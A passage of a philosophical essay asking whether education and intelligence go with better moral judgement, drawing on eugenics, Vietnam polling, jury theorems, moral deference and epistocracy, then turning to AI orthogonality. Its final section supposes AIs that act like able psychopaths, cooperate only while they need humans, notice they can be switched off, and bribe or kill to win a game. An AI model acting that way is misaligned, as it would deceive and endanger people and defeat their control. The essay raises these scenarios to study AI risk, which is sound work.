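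About thirty American states passed laws allowing officials to sterilise people without their consent, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under them. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Louis Brandeis, a widely admired liberal judge, voted with the majority, and the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic.

Aaronson's *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* quotes the philosopher John Gray's remark that many Enlightenment thinkers of the period supported eugenics. Aaronson objects that Gray is insinuating that Pinker might support it too. Even if the objection is fair, Gray's historical point is still a problem for the view that enlightened opinion is reliable.

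Opponents of eugenics included Catholics, Labour politicians and scientists, so the dispute was partly between educated people. The Catholic writer G. K. Chesterton attacked eugenics in a 1922 book, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. When a British MP tried to introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931, some Labour members objected that it was aimed at the working class, and the House of Commons rejected it. The anthropologist Franz Boas and the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan also criticised eugenics.

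Better reasoning exposed one of the eugenics movement's mistakes without ending its appeal. Many eugenicists thought that "feeble-mindedness" came from a single recessive gene, so that only people who inherited two copies would have the condition. Suppose 1% of people have two copies. If parents pair up at random, about 18% will be healthy carriers with one copy. Sterilising everyone with the condition would leave about 90% of the copies in the population. In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that it would take 22 generations to reduce the condition from one person in 100 to one in 1,000. He concluded that eugenicists needed a way to find the healthy carriers, not that eugenics was a bad idea.

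In a 1937 poll by the magazine *Fortune*, about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives". Without a breakdown by schooling, we can say at most that educated people led the eugenics movement and that much of the public came to agree with them. We can't conclude that less educated people had better moral judgment about sterilisation.

### Who opposed the Vietnam War?

Polls on the Vietnam War do have that breakdown. In January 1971, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Congress should require the government to bring all US troops home by the end of the year. The sociologist James Loewen gives the results in *Lies My Teacher Told Me* (1995):

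| Schooling | Wanted the troops home by the end of 1971 |
|---|---|
| Grade school | 80% |
| High school | 75% |
| College | 60% |
| All adults | 73% |

Over many years, Loewen asked audiences to guess these figures. By almost ten to one, they thought that college-educated people had been the most opposed to the war, reasoning that educated people are better informed and more critical. Loewen thinks the real pattern arose because educated people tend to have done well, and so are more inclined to trust the society that rewarded them, and because they have spent longer in schools that teach loyalty to it.

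The poll's result was typical. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that Americans with more schooling had generally been more supportive of the war. But schooling may not have been the reason, because older Americans and black Americans were more likely to oppose the war and, at the time, also had less schooling on average.

Part of the false memory probably comes from television pictures of protests at places like Berkeley and Columbia. In 1970, Philip Converse and Howard Schuman reported that graduates of the most selective universities were more opposed to the war than other graduates. This gives Aaronson some support, because it suggests that a small, very able group can differ from educated people as a whole. It also shows how easily people mistake that group's views for those of all graduates.

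Wanting the troops home from Vietnam was not always a moral judgement. Some people thought the war was unjust, while others thought only that too many Americans were dying in it. In surveys between 1978 and 1990, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the war had been fundamentally wrong and immoral, which is close to an agreed verdict. By that verdict, most college-educated people were right in 1971 to want the troops home, but people who had left school early were more likely to be right.

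### Reforms that came before public approval

The best evidence for educated people's moral judgment comes from reforms that judges or legislators made while most people opposed them. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down all state laws against marriage between black and white people. A year later, only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of such marriages, though college-educated people were more likely to approve. By 2021, 94% of Americans approved. Hardly anyone now defends the old laws, so this is as clear a success for educated opinion as we are likely to find. However, the same court had upheld compulsory sterilisation forty years earlier.

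In 1957, an official committee under John Wolfenden, a former headmaster, recommended legalising sex between men in England and Wales, provided that it was in private and both men were at least 21. Polls at the time found more people against the change than for it. Parliament did not make the change until 1967, after public opinion had shifted in its favour. A 1965 poll found that 63% did not think sex between men should be a crime, although 93% thought that gay men needed medical treatment.

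Legislators in Britain and France abolished the death penalty before most of the public supported abolition. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, against the wishes of a large majority. In 1986, when the British Social Attitudes survey first included the question, about three-quarters of people still wanted the death penalty for some crimes. Support first fell below half in 2014. In France, a poll found 62% in favour of the death penalty in September 1981, the month the National Assembly voted to abolish it.

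These votes are only indirect evidence about education. Legislators are better educated than most voters, but they also hear more evidence, answer to their parties and can sometimes ignore polls. In British surveys, which are more direct evidence, graduates have been less likely than others to support the death penalty.

People may also support a good reform for bad reasons. West Germany abolished the death penalty in its 1949 constitution, when most of the public wanted to keep it. Hans-Christoph Seebohm, from a small right-wing party, was the first member of the drafting assembly to propose this. Historians such as Richard Evans think he wanted to save Nazi war criminals from execution. The Social Democrats, who had opposed the death penalty for much longer, provided many of the votes.

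People also agree less about the death penalty than about interracial marriage. Someone who believes murderers deserve to die will think educated people got the abolition of the death penalty wrong.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

A defender of premise 3 can write a persuasive article about interracial marriage, gay rights and the death penalty, and a critic can write an equally persuasive one about Nazi doctors, eugenics, Vietnam and the learned clergymen who defended slavery. Both articles could be factually accurate. If educated people had been on the better side in 20 of 40 moral disputes, each writer would have 20 good examples to choose from.

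Selective memory adds to the problem, because we remember the intellectuals who argued for successful reforms and mostly forget those who argued for things we no longer want. Sidney and Beatrice Webb are better known for helping to found the London School of Economics than for supporting eugenics or publishing an admiring book about Stalin's Soviet Union in 1935. Educated people also write most history books. If they tend to pass on their values to their successors, past graduates will look wise partly because the people judging them share their values.

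The two sides' claims may be compatible. "Educated people were right" can mean that most of them held the better view, or that they held it more often than others did. On interracial marriage in 1968, educated Americans approved more often than the rest of the public, but most Americans in every group disapproved. On Vietnam in 1971, most of the college-educated favoured withdrawal, but a larger share of other people did. Premise 3 is a comparison, so the second meaning is the relevant one.

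A fair sample would start with disputes that nobody had chosen for their outcomes. For example, researchers could list every question about right and wrong that Gallup asked in several countries before 1975, and fix the list before looking at any answers. For each question, they would need the answers by level of schooling, adjusted for age, sex, race and religion. They would also want to know who stood to lose if either side won, since a dentist's view of the Nazis may reflect his rivalry with other practitioners as much as his education.

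The hardest part would be agreeing on the verdicts. Researchers could ask a panel of people with very different politics to judge each dispute without seeing how educated people had answered, then drop any question that badly split the panel. That would probably remove the death penalty but keep interracial marriage. It would stop anyone from adjusting the verdicts to suit the result, though it would not remove the bias of judging the past by the present.

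The list would also have to be long. With only six disputes, educated people would have to be on the better side in all six before we could reasonably rule out luck. With 40 disputes, they would need about 27. These numbers are too low if many questions are related, because ten questions about race may be one dispute that pollsters asked about ten times.

Such a study would still leave out some of the most important cases. Opinion polling began in the 1930s, long after Britain and the United States had abolished slavery, and pollsters have mostly worked in democracies. They could not have reliably asked Germans in 1938 what they thought of the persecution of the Jews. A sample of questions from free countries would therefore provide little evidence about how educated people judge moral questions when their government rewards bad judgments.

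## Whether informed people should have more authority on ethical questions

Premise 5 is that the moral judgement of educated and able people deserves extra trust, which can mean three kinds of authority. Suppose two patients need the last bed in an intensive care unit, and an experienced medical ethicist thinks the younger one should have it.

- Her opinion has authority as evidence if hearing it should make you more confident that it is right.
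- She is owed deference if you should adopt her opinion even though you can't see the reasons for it.
- She should have more power if her vote on the hospital's committee should count for more than other people's.

Treating someone's view as evidence, adopting that view, and giving the person more political power are separate things. You might treat a friend's dislike of a film as evidence without coming to share it, and accept your doctor's diagnosis without wanting to give her extra votes in an election. The people with the best claim to any of these kinds of authority are those who know the relevant facts, who aren't necessarily the most educated.

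### How much agreement proves

The best-known argument for trusting a group's judgement is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. It applies to a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

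If there are 101 voters and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), adding up all values of k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. So the theorem can't establish that informed people are good judges of morality. A large group just magnifies whatever tendency its members have.

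We can use the same assumptions to calculate how much informed people's opinions should move somebody who is undecided. Suppose 60 of the 101 favour a policy and 41 oppose it. If each is right 55% of the time, every supporter multiplies the odds that the policy is right by 55/45, or about 1.22, and every opponent divides them by the same amount. The opponents cancel out all but 19 of the supporters, so the odds rise from even to about 45 to 1, and the undecided person should be 98% confident that the policy is right.

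That is far too confident for a 60–41 split, because real people's errors aren't independent, even in a secret ballot. Two voters who never meet are likely to make the same mistake if they have read the same misleading book.

Schooling can have the same effect. Suppose 100 graduates took the same professor's course. On a moral question, each has a 30% chance of repeating the professor's view and otherwise thinks independently, and everyone, including the professor, is right 55% of the time. If the professor is right, each graduate has a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 68.5% chance of being right, and the majority is almost certainly right. If the professor is wrong, each graduate's chance drops to 0.7 × 0.55 = 38.5%, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. So the majority of these 101 people is right about 55% of the time, hardly better than the professor alone. Even if each graduate has only a 10%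 chance of repeating the professor's view, the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 84% if everyone thinks independently.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic version of Condorcet's jury theorem. In their version, a huge group is right about as often as its members' shared evidence and influences point towards the truth. If these are misleading on three moral questions out of ten, a million voters will get those three wrong. The German doctors who joined the Nazi party had similar training and incentives, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent people would have been.

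Correlated errors don't always ruin a group's judgement. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that, with a suitable voting rule, a very large group can still find the right answer if the average covariance between voters' errors, a measure closely related to correlation, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This could happen if the graduates had learned from a thousand different professors. When Catholics, Labour politicians and geneticists all criticised eugenics, their agreement was better evidence than the same number of critics from a single university department would have been.

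The theorem applies only to questions with right answers, but moral questions could have right answers even if moral realism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a society's shared moral standards could determine the right answers, as long as the society had settled those standards before the vote.

*Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, by the psychologists McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), argues that we should weigh people's moral opinions by how well they reason. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to find the answer. McAuliffe and McCullough argue that many people who disagree about morality are not peers. To judge whether an act was wrong, you have to work out who could have been harmed, whether anyone intended the harm, and whether you would say the same if the people involved were different.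 Someone who does one of these things badly is not a peer of someone who does them all well.

Part of McAuliffe and McCullough's evidence is circular, because they treat support for same-sex marriage and rejection of traditional views as signs of better judgement. Their argument about the separate steps doesn't have this problem, since we can often check whether someone has misread a person's intentions. They also warn against just counting how many educated people support a view. Some of the founders of the United States defended slavery with self-serving arguments, whereas Benjamin Franklin changed his mind after considering abolitionist arguments and observing black communities for himself. They conclude that you have to examine each side's reasoning and evidence.

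### What people would think if they knew more

When informed people hold different moral views from everyone else, the cause may be their knowledge or something else about them. For example, informed people tend to be richer, and rich people might oppose a tax whatever they knew about it.

Political scientists try to separate these explanations by estimating "enlightened preferences". Scott Althaus's 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including everything they would learn by living with the results of each choice. Nobody can measure those preferences, so Althaus and others estimate how people would answer a survey if they knew as much as the people who score highest on a quiz about politics.

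With a single demographic characteristic, the model looks like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

Here p is the probability that someone supports a policy, and K is their quiz score, from 0 to 1. D is 1 for people with some characteristic, such as being retired, and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets knowledge affect retired people differently from others. Researchers estimate a, b, c and d from the survey answers. They then set K to 1 for everyone, leave D unchanged, and recalculate each person's p. Real models include many more characteristics, such as income, race, religion and education.

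For example, suppose a survey about whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt gives a = 0, b = 0.8, c = −1 and d = 0.4. For a retired man who got a quarter of the quiz right, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.7, so his probability of supporting adoption is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or 33%. With full marks, it would be 0.8 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.2, which gives 55%. For a woman of working age with the same low score, full marks would raise the probability from 55% to 69%. If half the population were like him and half like her, support would rise from 44% to 62%. The model predicts that the retired man, if informed, would think like informed retired people, not like an informed student.

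*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied this method to American surveys from 1988 and 1992. It found that the public could look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) summarises later results from Althaus's book, in which informed opinion was less conservative on equal rights and the environment but more conservative on "morality issues". The average change in an individual's answer was about 12 percentage points on gay rights and 15 on abortion. Across all subjects, the average change in public opinion as a whole was only 6.5 points, because individual changes partly cancelled out.

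These findings don't fit the idea that knowledge makes people more liberal about everything. Someone who thinks the liberal view is usually better would have to say that knowledge improved people's views on equal rights but worsened their views on some other moral questions.

The gap between actual and informed opinion also changes over time. In *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) estimated informed opinion for American election years from 2004 to 2016. The gap on adoption by same-sex couples shrank substantially between 2004 and 2012, but the pattern for the death penalty was less clear. He suggests that facts had come to matter less to people's political opinions, so knowing more would have changed fewer minds.

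But he measured knowledge with four questions, none of them about adoption or executions. Respondents had to say which party controlled the House of Representatives and name its Speaker, the vice president and the chief justice. Ahlstrom-Vij defends such quizzes by pointing out that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. Even so, someone could get all four questions right without knowing how children raised by same-sex couples fare.

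A quiz also doesn't measure knowledge that comes from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model keeps this knowledge because it holds people's income and race constant. That preserves what people who have been hungry know, but it doesn't give that knowledge to anyone else. The "fully informed" version of a rich man knows who the Speaker is but still doesn't know what hunger feels like. This matters in ethics because much of what slaveholders failed to understand was what slavery did to its victims.

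The other main limit is that people who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways the survey missed. For example, they might be more curious, and curiosity might affect both their quiz scores and their views on immigration. Estimates can change a lot depending on which differences are held constant. Ahlstrom-Vij used a British survey to estimate how informed voters would have voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In his main model, support for remaining rose from 49.4% of respondents to 54.5%. It rose to 55.7% when he left out party and union membership, but only to 51.9% when he also accounted for authoritarian attitudes. He thinks there is a good reason to leave those attitudes out, since becoming informed might have prevented some people from developing them. But if authoritarian people are simply less interested in politics, leaving the attitudes out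 exaggerates the effect of knowledge.

More information might not help everyone, either. *Informed or Overwhelmed?* (Panish, 2025) found that among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information had less stable and less coherent opinions, mainly on technical issues. So when we predict what such a person would think if they knew enough to get full marks, we may be describing someone who would need greater cognitive ability as well as more information.

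### Accepting a moral view on trust

Even when informed people's agreement is good evidence, there may be something wrong with adopting their moral views without understanding them. The philosopher Alison Hills made the best-known case against this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

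Hills can grant that Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which Hills regards as a set of abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and working out what follows for similar cases. Eleanor doesn't know whether her friend's verdict also covers eggs or mussels. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and the philosopher Sarah McGrath both argue that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she is a little like Kant's shopkeeper, who does the right thing but not for the reason that makes it right.

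Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers other explanations of what might be wrong with deferring to others on moral questions: there may be no moral knowledge, people may be unable to pass it on just by telling each other things, or relying on others might damage a person's moral character.

McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) focuses on cases in which the adviser doesn't know any extra facts. If a vet tells Eleanor that pigs suffer in factory farms and she then decides not to eat them, nobody finds that strange. It is odder if she already knows everything the vet knows and still accepts his moral verdict on trust. McGrath later argued that this oddness is a puzzle for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the puzzle with geography. If Luc thinks Sarah is an expert on geography and she tells him that Tartu is in Estonia, he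 can believe her. If there are also moral facts, it is not obvious why he shouldn't believe a moral expert about them.

The same paper's solution is that moral deference looks suspicious because we usually regard other adults as our peers on moral questions. Even on a factual question, it would be odd to defer to a peer, as Luc would if he gave up his view of where Tartu is because somebody with the same atlas disagreed. If this is right, deference should seem less odd when one person clearly judges better than the other. For example, a man who knows he is too angry to be fair to his brother might sensibly accept his wife's view of what he owes his brother.

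The philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony by pointing to ordinary advice. People often ask friends what they ought to do because they are under pressure or suspect they are biased, and this is usually a sign of conscientiousness. When asking does seem bad, she thinks the problem is something other than relying on advice. For example, if a grown man has to ask whether he may hit a waiter for bringing the wrong soup, we worry that he didn't already know.

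In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also rejects Hills's account of understanding. She thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has been bullied may recognise cruelty more quickly than a philosopher who can define it.

Sliwa's examples show that moral deference can be sensible, but Hills is right that deference leaves something out. Still, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) objects that being less than ideal doesn't make deference bad. If the friend is right about meat, it would be better for the animals if Eleanor believed her now and worked out the reasons later. Refusing to defer would protect Eleanor's chance to reason for herself, but the animals would be worse off.

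### Finding someone to defer to

McGrath argues that we have no independent way to check whether someone is a moral expert. We can recognise a good weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, by checking whether it rains when she says it will. But to check a moral adviser's verdicts, we have to make moral judgements ourselves. Someone who opposes abortion and someone who supports it will therefore choose different advisers, and each will think their own has an excellent record.

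Some people conclude that moral expertise doesn't exist. In *A plea for moral deference*, Gopal Sreenivasan calls this the most basic objection to moral deference, and rejects it. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have advantages because they can spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts and have time to think. We can also check, without first settling the disputed question, whether an adviser knows the facts, contradicts herself or has something to gain. The last check would have raised doubts about the clergymen who defended slavery while depending on slaveholders for their living. But advisers who pass all these checks could still disagree.

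Experiments also give some reason to doubt philosophers' expertise. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man. The right answers can't depend on which version you read first.

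In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. People were more likely to object to diverting a runaway trolley if they had first read about pushing a man in front of one. The order even influenced which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, they encouraged people to pause and think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

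This is a reason not to defer to one philosopher's immediate reaction to a hard case, however well she can defend it. It doesn't show that philosophers judge worse than other people, and trolley dilemmas may not be typical. Order effects would also tend to cancel out across a large group whose members had read the cases in different orders.

### Extra votes for the informed

John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people more votes. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. In 1861 he added that educated voters should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. Britain gave many graduates a second vote, for members of Parliament who represented universities, until a 1948 law abolished those seats.

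One argument for plural voting is mathematical. If voters' errors are independent, a group makes the most accurate decisions when each person's vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is again the probability that the person is right. The weight is 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 0.20 for someone who is right 55% of the time, and zero for someone who is right 50% of the time, so the first person should have about twice as many votes as the second, and the third should have none.

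Giving weaker judges an equal vote can make a group less accurate. Suppose one person who is right 80% of the time joins a committee with two people who are right 55% of the time. The committee's majority would be right only 70% of the time, so the first person would do better alone. But the majority of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would be right 84% of the time, which is better than the expert. To design the best system, we would need to know how accurate each person is and how correlated their errors are, and we don't know either for moral questions.

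The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which people who know more rule or get extra voting power. As Ahlstrom-Vij explains, Brennan thinks citizens have a right not to have incompetent or morally unreasonable people make important decisions for them. Brennan compares voters to jurors, since both impose their decisions on people who can't escape them. Jurors who ignored the evidence and convicted someone out of dislike would wrong the defendant. He has proposed limiting the vote to citizens who can show that they are competent, perhaps by passing an exam.

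David Estlund, another philosopher, replies that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian could probably plan your meals better than you do, but that doesn't entitle her to choose your dinner. Estlund thinks a political system is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably object to it. Brennan has conceded that his proposal fails this test, so to defend it he has to reject the test.

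Brennan also answers that he only needs to show that incompetent people have no right to impose bad decisions on others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. You can stop a drunk man from driving a bus without claiming that sober passengers have a right to drive it. But once a country excludes some of its citizens from voting, the others govern them, and the excluded citizens can still ask what entitles the others to do so.

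Estlund's second reply, the demographic objection, is that educated voters may share biases because of their wealth, race or upbringing, and the harm from these biases could outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. We could try to correct for known differences, for example by giving extra weight to the votes of educated people from poor families. But Estlund thinks people could still reasonably suspect that there were other differences nobody had noticed. The gap Wodtke found between able white Americans' principles and the policies they supported gives some reason for this suspicion.

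Brennan answers that most people vote for what they think is good for their country, not just for themselves. He also doubts that uninformed votes protect poor people's interests, because voters who don't know which party would help them can't use their votes to help themselves. And he relies on estimates of enlightened preferences, in which knowledge still affects political preferences among people with the same income, sex and race.

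These estimates are a fair answer to the suggestion that known differences explain everything, but unmeasured differences could still play a part. It is also unclear who would set the exam. In parts of the American South, officials used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. A modern government might run an honest exam, but it would always have a motive to choose questions that its own supporters could answer.

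Ahlstrom-Vij tries to keep the benefits of knowledge without excluding anyone. In his "modelled democracy", everyone would give their opinions and take a political quiz. A statistical model would estimate how each person would have voted if informed, and those estimates would decide the election. He argues that what people really want is what they would want if they knew the facts. If a man votes to cut immigration because he wrongly believes it will make the country richer, he will later regret his vote, because it worked against his own aim.

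This argument is more convincing about facts than about values. The man already wanted prosperity, so correcting his mistake helps him get what he wants. But suppose he opposes abortion because he thinks a fetus has a right to life, and the model predicts that an informed person like him would support abortion. Unless his view rests on a factual mistake, using that prediction replaces his aim with someone else's, and he might not regret his original vote.

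### Informing a random sample

A citizens' assembly is another way to give knowledge more influence. Its members are chosen at random, hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and usually make a recommendation to the government or the public. Because people don't get more authority for the schooling they already have, an assembly largely avoids the demographic objection.

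In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. Its first topic was the country's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends of hearings and discussion, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. In 2023, about three-quarters of a French assembly of 184 citizens supported some form of assisted dying.

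Assemblies also provide a more direct test of how information affects people's opinions, because researchers can compare those opinions before and after the event. The political scientist James Fishkin has done this in "deliberative polls". At one in Texas in 2019, more than 500 Americans spent a long weekend discussing politics. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country before applying to live there fell from 79% to 40%. Differences in personality or upbringing can't explain that change, because these were the same people a few days apart.

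It is harder to tell what changed their minds. They had learned some facts, but they had also spent several days with strangers who disagreed with them, which might have made them more sympathetic or just more polite. The organisers choose the briefing material and could slant it. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may also differ from those who refuse. Althaus and Ahlstrom-Vij have a different worry, that nobody can acquire in a few days the habits of thinking and background knowledge that well-informed people have built up.

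The Irish assembly and the Irish public reached similar conclusions, but this doesn't show that either was right. Still, if someone asks why they should accept an assembly's advice, its supporters have a better answer than Mill had. They can say, "People like you heard both sides, and you might have been one of them."

### When being informed should count

Most ethical decisions involve both questions of fact and questions about what matters. Take a law that would let doctors help terminally ill patients die. People disagree about how often doctors misjudge how long a patient has left, and about how many patients would agree to die because their relatives pressed them. Suppose researchers estimate that for every 100 patients the law would spare from great suffering, one would die under pressure. Someone who doesn't know the research should usually defer on this figure to people who do, unless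 those people all rely on the same weak study or have something to gain. But no one can work out from the figure alone whether sparing the 100 patients justifies the one death.

One way to separate the two is to ask people whether a different figure would change their minds. If an opponent would accept the law at one death in 1,000, and a supporter would reject it at one in ten, they might agree once they had better evidence. If the opponent would reject the law even if nobody were pressured into dying, because she thinks killing is always wrong, knowing more about medicine won't settle their dispute.

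Informed people's opinions can still be evidence about the value-laden part of a question. A doctor who has cared for hundreds of dying patients may have noticed something about dignity or fear that a healthy voter has never thought about. Her view may also be biased because she has become used to suffering or worries about lawsuits. It deserves more weight if she can explain it to people outside her profession, and if people with different training and interests reach it independently. Deferring to her without understanding her reasons makes most sense when a decision can't wait and the person making it has good grounds to distrust his own judgement.

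The case for giving informed people more authority is good only for the factual part of an ethical question. In assisted dying, for example, a hospital can reasonably let doctors alone decide whether a patient is terminally ill. It would be much harder to justify giving doctors extra votes on how to weigh one patient's relief from suffering against another's being pressured into dying. Everyone who might one day be in either patient's position has a stake in that choice, and a medical degree doesn't show that doctors would weigh those interests more fairly.

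## Whether the human pattern extends to other agents

Premise 6 is that the pattern found in humans holds for agents in general. The human evidence is patchy, but even if it clearly showed that smarter people have better values and act on them, we would still need a reason to expect the same of a machine.

### Aaronson's conditional

Aaronson argued that anyone who accepts practical orthogonality has to stop seeing education as a means of moral improvement. This doesn't follow, because knowledge can improve people who already care somewhat about others without improving an agent that doesn't.

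Suppose a boy steals sweets from a corner shop because he thinks the owner is rich and won't notice. He stops when he finds out that she can hardly pay her rent. The information changes his behaviour because he already dislikes hurting people. A thief who cares about nobody could learn the same fact and keep stealing, since all it tells him is that she probably can't afford a security camera.

In a simple model, an agent steals if its gain is greater than c × H, where H is the harm it believes it will do and c is how much it cares about others compared with itself. Say the gain is 10 and the true harm is 100, but the agent believes the harm is only 20. If c is 0.2, the believed harm counts for 4, so the agent steals. Once it learns the truth, the harm counts for 20, and it stops. If c is zero, the harm counts for nothing, so the agent keeps stealing even after it learns the truth. If c is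 negative, as it might be in someone who enjoys cruelty, learning the truth makes stealing more attractive.

In a population where almost everyone has a c above zero, better-informed people will tend to behave better. We can't infer from this how agents whose c is zero would behave. Because c stayed the same in each of these cases, education can improve conduct without changing anyone's final goals.

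Aaronson could reply that education also raises c, since he credits it with widening people's circles of empathy. Perhaps it does, as when a novel about slavery makes a reader care about people she had never thought about. But that reader could already be moved by a character's suffering. If the novel raises her c from 0.1 to 0.3, we can't infer that it would raise c from zero in an agent without that capacity.

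Aaronson's conditional would hold if practical orthogonality were a claim about humans too, but people who worry about AI don't need it to be. They can consistently say that intelligence predicts goals fairly well among humans and poorly among the machines we are likely to build, though they may be wrong about the machines.

### Why a human correlation might stop at humans

Almost all humans are born with some capacity for sympathy and shame and grow up depending on other people. A correlation between intelligence and morality in humans could depend on these shared features and be absent in agents that lack them. Among children, for example, a large vocabulary probably goes with knowing a lot about other people's feelings, because children learn both by talking to people. If an agent acquired its vocabulary some other way, the size of that vocabulary would be no reason to expect it to recognize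 when someone is sad.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the human case by how the brain is organised. In a 2022 series of essays on brain-like AI, he distinguished the parts that learn from experience, mainly the cortex, from the parts that supply innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks our social instincts depend on those drives. Engineers might build an AI that has the learning parts but not the social drives, and it could learn everything about human morality without being moved by it. Byrnes expects such an AI's motives to be more like a very able psychopath's than an ordinary person's. This fits the finding that psychopathy and cognitive ability are almost unrelated, which suggests that ability doesn't supply the concern for others that psychopaths lack.

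Some critics of this kind of reply cite the criminological finding that people with higher test scores commit fewer crimes. They argue that anyone who thinks the link stops at humans needs to explain why. Defenders of orthogonality have answered that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but it would be mad to throw together a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V and trust it to be safe. The critics reply that we know why large rockets are safer. An explosion would cost more, so their builders test them more, but nobody tests clever brains more carefully than other brains.

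This is a fair challenge, but research on crime suggests an answer. Able people often have good jobs to lose, and they can foresee what prison would do to their lives. A machine might have the foresight without the job or the fear of prison. Similarly, able players cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when their partners could retaliate, and cooperated much less when the games were likely to end sooner. Machines seem most likely to share the skill of noticing when good behaviour benefits them, which might make them reliable partners for as long as they need us.

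The human pattern does not hold consistently even across groups of humans. Wodtke found that higher ability was associated with rejecting racial stereotypes among white Americans born after 1950, but not among those born around 1910. If the correlation can differ between people born forty years apart in the same country, we should hesitate to apply it to agents that aren't human.

Extrapolating to a superintelligence also means going far beyond the data. The correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice is about −0.2, so we would expect someone one standard deviation above average in ability to be 0.2 standard deviations less prejudiced than average. If the same relationship held for a machine ten standard deviations above average, it would be two standard deviations less prejudiced, or less prejudiced than about 98% of people. But nobody has observed a mind that capable, and Carl found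 that some political trends change direction well within the human range of ability.

### Could a superintelligence fail to question its goals?

A stronger case for premise 6 doesn't depend on extrapolating from humans. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear AI use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

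A chess program finds excellent moves, but it poses no threat because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it runs on electricity, that people can switch it off, and that its opponents can be bribed or killed. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could notice all this would not also ask whether winning at chess is important.

They illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, the program must be able to think of robbing a bank to pay a bribe, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning, but never work out that some things matter more than Go. They see no good reason why its thinking would be limited in that way.

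In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that a machine could consider all these thoughts and still reject some of them. Intelligence partly consists in not accepting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has, and by that standard changing its goal would usually be a mistake.

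Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the AI's goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then give up its paperclip goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

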